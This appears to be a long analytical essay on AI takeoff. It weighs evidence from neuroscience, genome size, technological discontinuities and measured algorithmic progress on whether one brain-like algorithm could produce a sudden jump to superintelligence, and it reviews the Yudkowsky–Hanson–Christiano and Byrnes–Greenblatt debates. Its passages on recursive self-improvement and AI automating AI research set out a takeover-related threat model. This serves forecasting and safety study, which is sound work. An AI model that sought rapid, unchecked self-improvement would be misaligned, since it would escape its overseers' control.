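In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle turned this observation into a theory. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his remark that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", and he thought the same of the sensory areas. On this view, an area's job depends on its connections, so understanding how one local circuit operates would explain much of the rest. Mountcastle thought that the brain's major structures all consist of repeated circuits, which differ between structures. Within a single structure, according to *The columnar organization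 of the neocortex* (1997), the circuits are similar in basic design and operation.

The word "algorithm" for this shared operation comes from Jeff Hawkins, who popularised Mountcastle's theory in a 2004 book, and not from Mountcastle himself. The difference matters because similar anatomy is only weak evidence of a shared method of learning, just as two identical computer chips can run different programs. A better test is whether one area of cortex can learn the job of another.

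### The rewired ferrets

The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues ran that test on ferrets, which are born very early in their development. Soon after birth, the researchers cut off the usual input to the part of the thalamus that handles sound. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into that region instead, and it passed visual signals to the auditory cortex through its normal connections.

The auditory cortex normally has a one-dimensional map that follows the length of the inner ear, but Sur (2015), in *Cortical Development*, reports that the rewired cortex formed a two-dimensional map of visual space. Many of its cells also came to prefer edges at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that these cells were as selective for angle as those in normal visual cortex.

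However, the cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in normal visual cortex, where cells that prefer different angles sit around central points, like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues counted 4.5 of these points per square millimetre in normal visual cortex and 1.1 in rewired auditory cortex. The new input had also changed the long-range connections. Those traced from small patches of tissue formed about 12 clusters in both visual and rewired cortex, compared with 4 in normal auditory cortex, though the clusters in rewired cortex tended to be larger than those in visual cortex.

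To test whether the animals could use these signals, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go one way for a light seen by the normal side and the other way for a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that a ferret that experienced the signal as a sound should have gone the way it had learned for sounds, but the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights.

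The researchers then checked which part of the brain was responsible. Makin and Krakauer's *Against cortical reorganisation* describes the results for one animal. Damage to the normal visual pathway on the rewired side made no significant difference, while damage to the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced the animal's ability to detect light but not its ability to detect sound. Rewired ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, although they saw less detail than with the normal pathway.

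The visual tasks in these experiments, noticing a light and comparing stripes, were much simpler than recognising an object or judging its distance. The auditory and visual areas were also already alike, since both receive signals from the senses through the thalamus. The experiments therefore support the idea that several sensory areas share a method of learning, but they don't establish that the areas people use for planning or language work the same way.

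### Regional differences and innate skills

The cortex is not perfectly uniform even before birth. Sur describes genes that are active in only some areas before any signals arrive from the thalamus. In primates, the main visual area has twice the density of neurons found elsewhere in the cortex.

Transplants in rats show how quickly cortical areas become committed. If researchers move future visual cortex into the area for touch early enough, it connects to its new surroundings and forms the cell clusters that normally serve the whiskers. After about day 16 of development, still before birth, the tissue instead tends to connect to the visual part of the thalamus. The change comes earlier for outgoing connections, between days 12 and 14.

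Makin and Krakauer go further and argue that the cortex can never take on arbitrary functions, even early in life. For example, they cite research on cats that grew up deaf. When researchers temporarily shut down one of the higher auditory areas by cooling it, the cats became worse at turning towards things they saw, so that area had come to help with vision. Cooling the main auditory area had no such effect.

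Regional differences in the brain do not rule out a single learning algorithm, because the same algorithm could run in every area with different numbers of cells, different connections and different inputs. But a designer would have to specify those differences too, so the full description would be longer than that of one repeated circuit.

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow.

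Such examples count against the idea that animals learn everything from scratch, but Byrnes's claim is narrower. Spiders have no cortex, and other parts of the brain could supply many of a mammal's inborn skills. Faces are a harder case for him, because babies can tell them apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight. Zador thinks inborn circuits provide such a scaffold, which lets an animal learn particular things very quickly.

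### How much fits in a genome

The genome limits how much of this can be inborn. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it holds at most

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits

or about 750 megabytes. Zador estimates that the brain has 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron from 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

10^11 × 10^3 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

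Listing each of the brain's connections would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if the genome did nothing but describe the brain. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing the connections. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

The calculation is good evidence that the brain's starting design is far simpler than the adult brain. It is weaker evidence that the design is simple enough for the one-algorithm argument, because a complicated program can easily fit in 750 megabytes. That limit also applies to the whole genome, so the part that specifies the learning algorithm could be tiny or fairly large.

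A small genome can encode a specific skill, so it need not contain a general learner. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues trained a small network, their artificial genome, to generate the connections of a larger one. The larger network had about 600,000 adjustable numbers and the artificial genome about 2,000. Without further training, the larger network recognised 94% of handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for an ordinary trained network.

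The skill did not make the network a better learner in general. When Shuvaev and colleagues retrained it to recognise clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random settings. But the first two layers of a network trained on photographs, compressed in the same way, did help a new network learn to read house numbers. Brains may likewise inherit both specific skills and more general aids to learning, and we cannot tell the proportions from the size of the genome.

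A short design can also be very hard to find. Zador points out that evolution selected the genome's contents over hundreds of millions of years and quadrillions of animal lives. He treats this as an outer loop of learning, with each animal's learning as the inner loop. A child who learns to recognise a giraffe from a single picture benefits from both. Levin's search has the same difficulty in an extreme form.

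### The distance from chimpanzees

The small evolutionary distance between humans and chimpanzees also suggests that the brain's design is simple. Byrnes notes that humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets despite it. Zador adds that the basic organisation of the cortex was in place about 100 million years ago, while modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

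Neuron counts support this view. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, found that the human brain has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the expected share of them in the cortex, based on how other primate brains scale. It stands out only in its total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan.

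If humans are scaled-up primates, one brain design can support both a monkey's abilities and a physicist's, which is evidence for a general learner. It also means that human intelligence may not have required a new algorithm, because tripling the number of neurons is more like adding computing power than changing the algorithm.

The comparison with chimpanzees still seems to show a small change producing an enormous gain. AI Impacts objects that evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, not for the things at which humans now excel, and early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives by that standard. An ability can improve quickly from almost nothing if there was previously no pressure to improve it. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at skills such as mathematics and programming. AI Impacts infers that someone who aimed at human skills from the start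 could probably build a humanlike but somewhat less capable system with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's.

### Culture as an alternative explanation

AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains most of human success. Language lets people share discoveries and pass them on, so a group can know far more than any of its members could work out alone. The timing fits this explanation, since people had modern brains for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and they built rockets about 12,000 years after the first farms.

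Culture could turn a small difference between brains into a large difference in achievement. Suppose one species forgets slightly more than it discovers, so its knowledge shrinks by 1% each generation. Another species learns a little better, and its knowledge grows by 1% each generation. After 500 generations, or roughly 12,500 years, the second species knows about 145 times as much as it did at the start, while the first has lost almost everything. A modest improvement in learning or communication could have moved humans from losing knowledge to accumulating it.

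Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because people must be able to absorb it and add to it. Byrnes gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a grammatical language to copy. Chimpanzees raised among people do not acquire human culture the way children do.

Language models already learn from a large part of humanity's written knowledge. If, as the cultural explanation holds, much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from access to accumulated knowledge, existing AI systems have already closed part of it without a brain-like algorithm. Such an algorithm would then have a smaller advantage over them than humans have over chimpanzees.

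### Evolution's small steps and an engineer's copy

The brain's evolution gives little support to the claim that a general learner would be found all at once. Natural selection tends to preserve a change only if it helps the animals that carry it, so the brain had to be useful at nearly every stage. Fish, mice, monkeys and chimpanzees all survive with less capable versions. This is evidence against the premise that incomplete versions of a general method are weak.

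Engineers who copy a finished design do not have to follow evolution's path. They might build nine parts of the cortex's circuit correctly, misunderstand the tenth, and have a machine that learns almost nothing. A laboratory can keep such a machine running for years, which evolution never had to do. AI Impacts mentions a similar possibility, that AI's precursors might be useless, as half a word processor is. Byrnes expects the last stage to go quickly, because researchers who understood the outline could fill in the details from about 100,000 neuroscience papers. This is part of his case for a sharp takeoff.

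Copying a simpler brain first would not necessarily make progress gradual. Zador suggested in 2019 that AI should aim to match a mouse, and that the step from mouse to human might be smaller than the step from the AI of the time to a mouse. If mouse and human brains share a design, a team with a working artificial mouse brain might need little more than extra neurons and training to reach human-level ability. But language models learned to write and program without first acquiring a mouse's physical skills, so capable AI would already exist by the time anyone copied a mouse brain.

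A simple design also might not be quick to complete. One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that modern language models took many years of research to develop, even though a guide of about 30 pages could explain their core, and that the brain looks far more complex.

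## How large past algorithmic advances have been

Evolution produced the human brain only once, but people have replaced old methods with better ones many times, and researchers have measured some of the gains. If the one-algorithm argument is right, finding the algorithm would be an advance far above the earlier trend. The history of technology, including past large ideas in machine learning, gives some idea of how often such advances happen.

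### AI Impacts' survey of past technologies

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the price of books and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve to measure how many years ahead of the trend each new record was. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that ten events were clearly more than 100 years ahead, and another five were 10 to 100 years ahead. A further 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-fitting curve, but those trends were too noisy or too short for the gap to mean much.

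These are the ten large events:

| Event | Measure that jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of a man-made object |
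| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives, weight for weight |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

Nuclear weapons are the closest match to the one-algorithm argument. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. If the earlier growth was exponential, power had been doubling roughly every 500 years, and the jump was worth

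log2(4,500 ÷ 2) × 500 ≈ 5,600 years

Grace (2015) estimates that nuclear weapons raised the explosive power of a given weight of material by about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The size of the jump depends on the measure, though, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much explosive power a given sum of money could buy. The weapons used a newly discovered physical process, and a chain reaction has a threshold because it needs a critical mass of material. Some observers expect a similar jump in AI, partly because a new algorithm needs no factories.

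The transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. No aircraft could make the crossing until 1919, so the record for crossing speed rose all at once by 16 years' worth of improvement. This resembles the premise that incomplete versions of a general method are weak. But the early aircraft were weak only when judged by whether they could cross an ocean, and anyone who tracked their speed and range could have seen the jump coming.

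About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear discontinuity. That figure is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked many trends in the hope of finding jumps. They also paid for suggestions, with bounties of $50 to $500 according to Discover magazine. On average, large discontinuities accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress and occurred about once per thousand years in each trend. Most came after 1800, so the rate for a modern technology may be higher.

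Many of the jumps were also in measures that nobody was trying very hard to improve for their own sake. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single product feature, such as ship size, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting small and unclear ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A builder can push one feature far ahead by sacrificing others. For example, the *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city. AI developers compete on overall usefulness, which is closer to the measures that seldom jumped. Grace leaves open whether concentrated effort makes jumps rarer.

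Earlier work on algorithms found smoother progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Over several decades, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware to progress in these areas, mostly in small steps.

### Yearly gains in language models

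Nobody can observe the quality of an algorithm directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually infer it from whatever progress the growth in computing leaves unexplained, much as economists infer productivity growth. In the simplest version,

capability = quality of algorithms × training computing

If capability rises 12-fold while computing rises fourfold, better algorithms account for the remaining factor of three.

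Ho and colleagues used this general approach in 2024 on hundreds of language models. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving roughly every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match one 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, a gain of about 1.7 times a year.

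An estimate of this kind counts anything else the formula leaves out as algorithmic progress. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the language-model figure might be about ten times too high, because models that used more computing power also tended to look more efficient. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead measured individual improvements and added them up. They found a gain of about 3,360 times over the same period, or 2.1 times a year.

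### Small refinements and two large changes

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, in which researchers revert one part of a system to an older version and measure the effect. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and recorded how much computing each version needed to reach the same loss.

No single refinement halved the computing needed. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it. A better procedure for adjusting the weights gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44, and a different function inside each artificial neuron gave 1.17. Changing how the learning rate varied during training made almost no difference.

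The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T's engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T. Testing parts separately can therefore exaggerate what each one contributed.

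Published estimates for other improvements, including better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces, raise the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

Scale explains much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, all below 30 million parameters, and fitted each design's results to the curve

loss = 1.9 + A ÷ C^α

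where C is the computing used and 1.9 is the loss that no design can avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer like those of 2017, and 0.093 for a modern one. So the later refinements hardly changed how fast the loss fell, but the move from LSTMs to transformers did. An LSTM has to carry everything it has read in a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at each earlier word, which may be why it makes better use of extra computing.

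In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times to 29 times. Extending the curves to the amounts of computing developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

The other large change was a better rule for dividing computing between model size and data. Under an influential 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times as much computing would train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each. The older rule did little harm at the sizes its designers had tested, but the imbalance compounds with every further increase in computing. For a large model of 2023, the correction was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much computing.

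At 2023 levels of computing, the total divides roughly as follows:

352 (transformers) × 3.7 (the budget rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in doublings, so that a fourfold gain counts twice as much as a twofold one.

The exact figures are uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may have contributed more than they assume. Their finding that a few ideas matter most is more reliable than their estimate of how much those ideas matter, because the two large changes supplied most of the gain for all the exponents they tried.

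### How a large idea can look small

Suppose a laboratory tests a new design in a cheap run and finds that the old design would need 1.5 times as much computing to match it. That is no better than an ordinary refinement. But suppose the two designs have the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers and LSTMs. If a later run is x times the size of the test, the old design would need

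1.5 × x^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) = 1.5 × x^0.388

times as much computing as the new one. The computing behind notable models has been growing about 4.1-fold a year, so if the largest runs start at the size of the test, the advantage develops like this:

| Size of run, relative to the test | Years later | Computing the old design needs, relative to the new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 9 |
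| 10,000 | 6.5 | 53 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 320 |

The new design's avoidable loss is less than 3% lower than the old one's in the first test and 32% lower in the largest run. Its efficiency relative to the old design has risen by about 73% a year, even though nobody has improved it.

Yearly rates of algorithmic progress therefore depend on the point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues examined a series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same further improvement, which doubled efficiency at every size. The models' efficiency rose by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but didn't rise at all relative to transformers without that improvement. Estimated efficiency can thus grow smoothly as models get larger because of a single earlier advance, in this case the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

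Small developers also gained much less than large ones. For those limited to very small runs, a decade of better algorithms may have produced a gain of about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give for hardware.

If the gain from a new method needs more computing power than anyone has, it will arrive only as computing budgets grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same point about a future in which AI systems rapidly produce better algorithms, since capability would not improve until there was enough computing power to exploit them.

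But the largest developers can now run models millions of times larger than those used in cheap tests. A developer that went straight to full scale with the design in the example would get the 320-fold gain in a single step. It could justify the expense by running tests of several sizes and comparing the slopes, since the advantage would already have grown sixfold at 100 times the original size. Developers would be more likely to miss a method that did worse than the old one in small tests, and Gundlach and colleagues think such methods may exist.

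### The transformer and reasoning models

The transformer is the largest single advance in these estimates, with a 60-fold gain according to Ho and colleagues. That equals about four years of progress at a rate of 2.8 times a year. But that rate includes the transformer, and at the slower rate without it, the same gain equals nearly seven years. Both figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

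The figure could be much larger if ordinary refinements are as weak as Gundlach and colleagues found. The refinements they counted between 2017 and 2023 gave a combined 2.6-fold gain, and at that pace a 60-fold gain would take about 26 years. This comparison uses progress from after the transformer appeared and leaves out better data, so it doesn't establish a discontinuity. But it does show that whether the transformer looks like a modest step or a huge one depends on how fast the field would have moved without it.

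Reasoning models, a more recent candidate, write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that this change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, or a little over two years of progress at the rate above. The models cost considerably more to run, which offsets some of the gain.

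Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and judged each by how well it predicted the results of later models, which were left out of the fit. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

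The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Several things also changed within a few months, including how much computing models used while answering. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but weaker evidence that one idea improved performance in every field.

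### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap forward at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checks this claim against the public evidence. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

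The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so much of the increase may have come from more searching. On curl, a widely used program that earlier AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

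The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Because the earlier trend was so steep, the step put the model only seven months ahead of it, about a seventeenth of the ten years needed for a moderate discontinuity. The results don't show what caused the improvement. It could have come from a larger model as easily as from a new method.

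### A jump or a steeper slope

A jump lifts an index above its old trend by a fixed amount, while a steeper slope keeps widening the gap. Suppose an index has been rising by one point a month. A jump worth seven months of progress puts it seven points above the old trend permanently. If the slope doubles instead, the index is also seven points above the old trend after seven months, so the two cases look the same at that point. A year later, the gap is still seven points after the jump, but 19 points with the doubled slope.

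AI Impacts found that sharp changes in the rate of progress often coincide with discontinuities. Fifteen of its trends had such a change, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for a superconductor, for example, rose from about 30 degrees above absolute zero in 1986 to over 90 the next year and about 125 by 1988, as researchers explored a new family of materials.

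The strongest recent evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

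Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems' help with research. Readers can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

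Some observers see a jump in the same data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change of pace, but thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the figures and found that they also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. There are too few models to tell how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

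The cause is also disputed. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not increase until late 2025. If reasoning training caused the first speedup and AI research assistants caused the second, a company with both might be expected to progress about four times as fast as before, but each company's pace has doubled only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, in which case METR's figure partly measures the spread of an existing method.

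All these estimates concern well-specified tasks, on which progress may be faster than in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with OpenAI's internal data. At an 80% success rate, the trends imply that models can handle tasks 33 times as long as those they manage in the company's real research. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

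### Precedents for a new kind of method

The estimates for language models compare one neural network with another. LSTMs, transformers and reasoning models all learn by gradually adjusting weights to reduce errors or earn rewards, and developers of each new design reused most of the data, software and hardware from the last. Byrnes expects a method less closely related to these. He also thinks it would need only a consumer graphics card, whereas the transformer's advantage was largest for developers with the most computing power. Progress from such a different method might not follow the same pattern, so steady progress within deep learning is only modest evidence against a jump from outside it.

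The closest precedent in AI is the arrival of deep learning. AlexNet, a convolutional network, won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, and its win led much of the field to abandon hand-designed features. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's result was only a few years ahead of the contest's earlier trend. But that trend was very short, and AlexNet is a single case. Neural networks had also been in development for decades by then and already had practical uses, such as reading handwritten digits.

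## Whether one discovery would cause an abrupt jump

Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that technologies with a lot of money at stake seldom see a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. AI Impacts also cites the rarity of sudden jumps against the one-algorithm argument, reasoning that society has invented many simple things and discontinuities are still rare, so a simple invention is unlikely to cause one. Even if a simple, better general learner exists, something else would have to make its discovery abrupt.

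### From Hanson and Yudkowsky to Christiano

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on their shared blog whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky called this event "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes him defining it as a local increase in capability, over hours or weeks, that leaves one system far smarter than anything else.

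Hanson's main counterexample was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s Engelbart led a team that built computer tools and used them to build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but a few years later it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few missing insights had held Engelbart back. He thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

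Yudkowsky replied that an AI could work on improving itself. He expected an abrupt jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. He thought the gains would stay inside one system because AI designs were too different to share what they had learned. In 2008, a programmer could get raw data for a new program, but not knowledge that another program had already learned. Developers can now reuse such knowledge. For example, they build medical language models from general models that have already learned to read and write. This reuse could become impossible again if a new method were too different from current networks to build on them.

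Yudkowsky developed his case in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. As Byrnes reads it, the report treats human brains as very inefficient and human institutions as even more so, which would make AI much better than people at AI research. Yudkowsky also thought the gap between humans and chimpanzees weakly suggested a threshold, where adding the last missing part makes a mind far more powerful. The one-algorithm argument depends on such a threshold, but many small discoveries could drive self-improvement without one.

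The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side of the debate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that someone will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI first, because it is easier to build, and that this version would already transform the world. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so people would see extraordinary growth before the most powerful systems arrived.

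One reader suggested that a jump requires only that researchers have been solving some crucial subproblem with an algorithm whose computing requirements grow much faster than necessary. Christiano replied that he knew of no such case with a significant economic impact, and that his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common. Zadik and colleagues' method for finding a hidden direction fits the reader's description, but it fails on noisy data, so it has little practical value for a general learner.

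In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of work. This is a good reason to expect gradual progress in language models, which thousands of people are trying to improve, but a weaker reason to expect it in a method that few people are working on.

### Byrnes's forecast and Greenblatt's reply

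Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on self-improvement. He expects a system with human-level abilities to need about a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his figure is about 2 × 10^22. He guesses that the method is 5 to 25 years away. He expects superintelligence within two years of the method first doing something impressive that language models cannot, after at most about 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a forecast that starts from language models, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years.

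His main reason is that language models and brains learn differently. Language models quickly reach a useful level by imitating human text, but he thinks imitation becomes much less helpful beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess, and the same learning process that brought it to human level should take it further. He also challenges gradualists to name a bottleneck that would let the method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work.

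Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered this challenge in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* by arguing that the bottleneck is efficiency. An early version of the method might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts, but already outperform people at some specific tasks. Developers could run that version on a large cluster and combine it with language models. Greenblatt expects such a cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

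By Byrnes's figures, a version that needed 1,000 times as many operations as he budgets would use 2 × 10^25, which one company could already afford in 2022. Closing that gap would take 6.3 years if efficiency tripled every year, but six months if it rose tenfold every two months.

Byrnes expects researchers to make the easy efficiency improvements early, while the method still looks irrelevant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of engineering could shorten. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models have had a long series of efficiency gains because they rely on data and computing in a way that a brain-like system would not. Early improvements are plausible if researchers develop the method on small machines, but someone with a large cluster might try it before it was efficient, and the first promising results would give them a strong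 reason to do so.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could add a large amount of imitation to a brain-like system and get useful results sooner. Byrnes replies that an urge to copy would probably make learning worse, since a person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means instead of repeating it. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that, on this comparison, language models would automate a substantial part of human work before the new method overtook them, and that the new method would need vast computing resources to do so, far more than a small project with one graphics card would have.

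The discovery would cause a jump only if the new method had a large advantage at a scale developers can already afford, and partial versions of it offered little benefit. The hardware would have to exist already, training would have to be quick, and rivals would have to be slow to copy the method. The gain would also have to appear in some measure of useful work.

### How many years a gain is worth

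If a discovery cuts the computing needed for a given result by some factor, and computing needs were already falling by a steady factor each year, the discovery is worth

log(gain from the discovery) ÷ log(usual yearly gain)

years of progress. At a threefold yearly gain, a tenfold discovery is worth 2.1 years and a thousandfold discovery 6.3.

Whether one discovery would cause an abrupt jump depends heavily on how fast AI usually improves. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the yearly gain from better algorithms at 2.1-fold, and Ho and colleagues at 2.8-fold. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that all sources of progress together, including larger training budgets, are equivalent to multiplying computing power by about 15 each year.

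| Usual yearly gain | Value of a 10-fold discovery | Value of a 1,000-fold discovery | Discovery worth ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (algorithms) | 3.1 years | 9.3 years | 1,700-fold |
| 2.8-fold (algorithms) | 2.2 years | 6.7 years | 30,000-fold |
| 3-fold (example) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 59,000-fold |
| 15-fold (all progress) | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 580 billion-fold |

The algorithm rates suit a measure such as the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The 15-fold rate suits a measure of what the best systems can do, because growing budgets would have improved those systems anyway. A thousandfold discovery would fall short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity on either measure, though it would come close at the slowest rate.

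Byrnes's forecast implies an efficiency gain of more than 1,000-fold, because his system would also be far more capable than GPT-4. If a language model needed 100 times GPT-4's computing to match his system, the gain would be 100,000-fold. A gain of that size would take 15.5 years at the slowest rate in the table and 4.3 years at the fastest. Byrnes thinks that no amount of computing would let a language model match his system. In that case, the efficiency gain has no definite size, and the jump could be measured only by the system's results.

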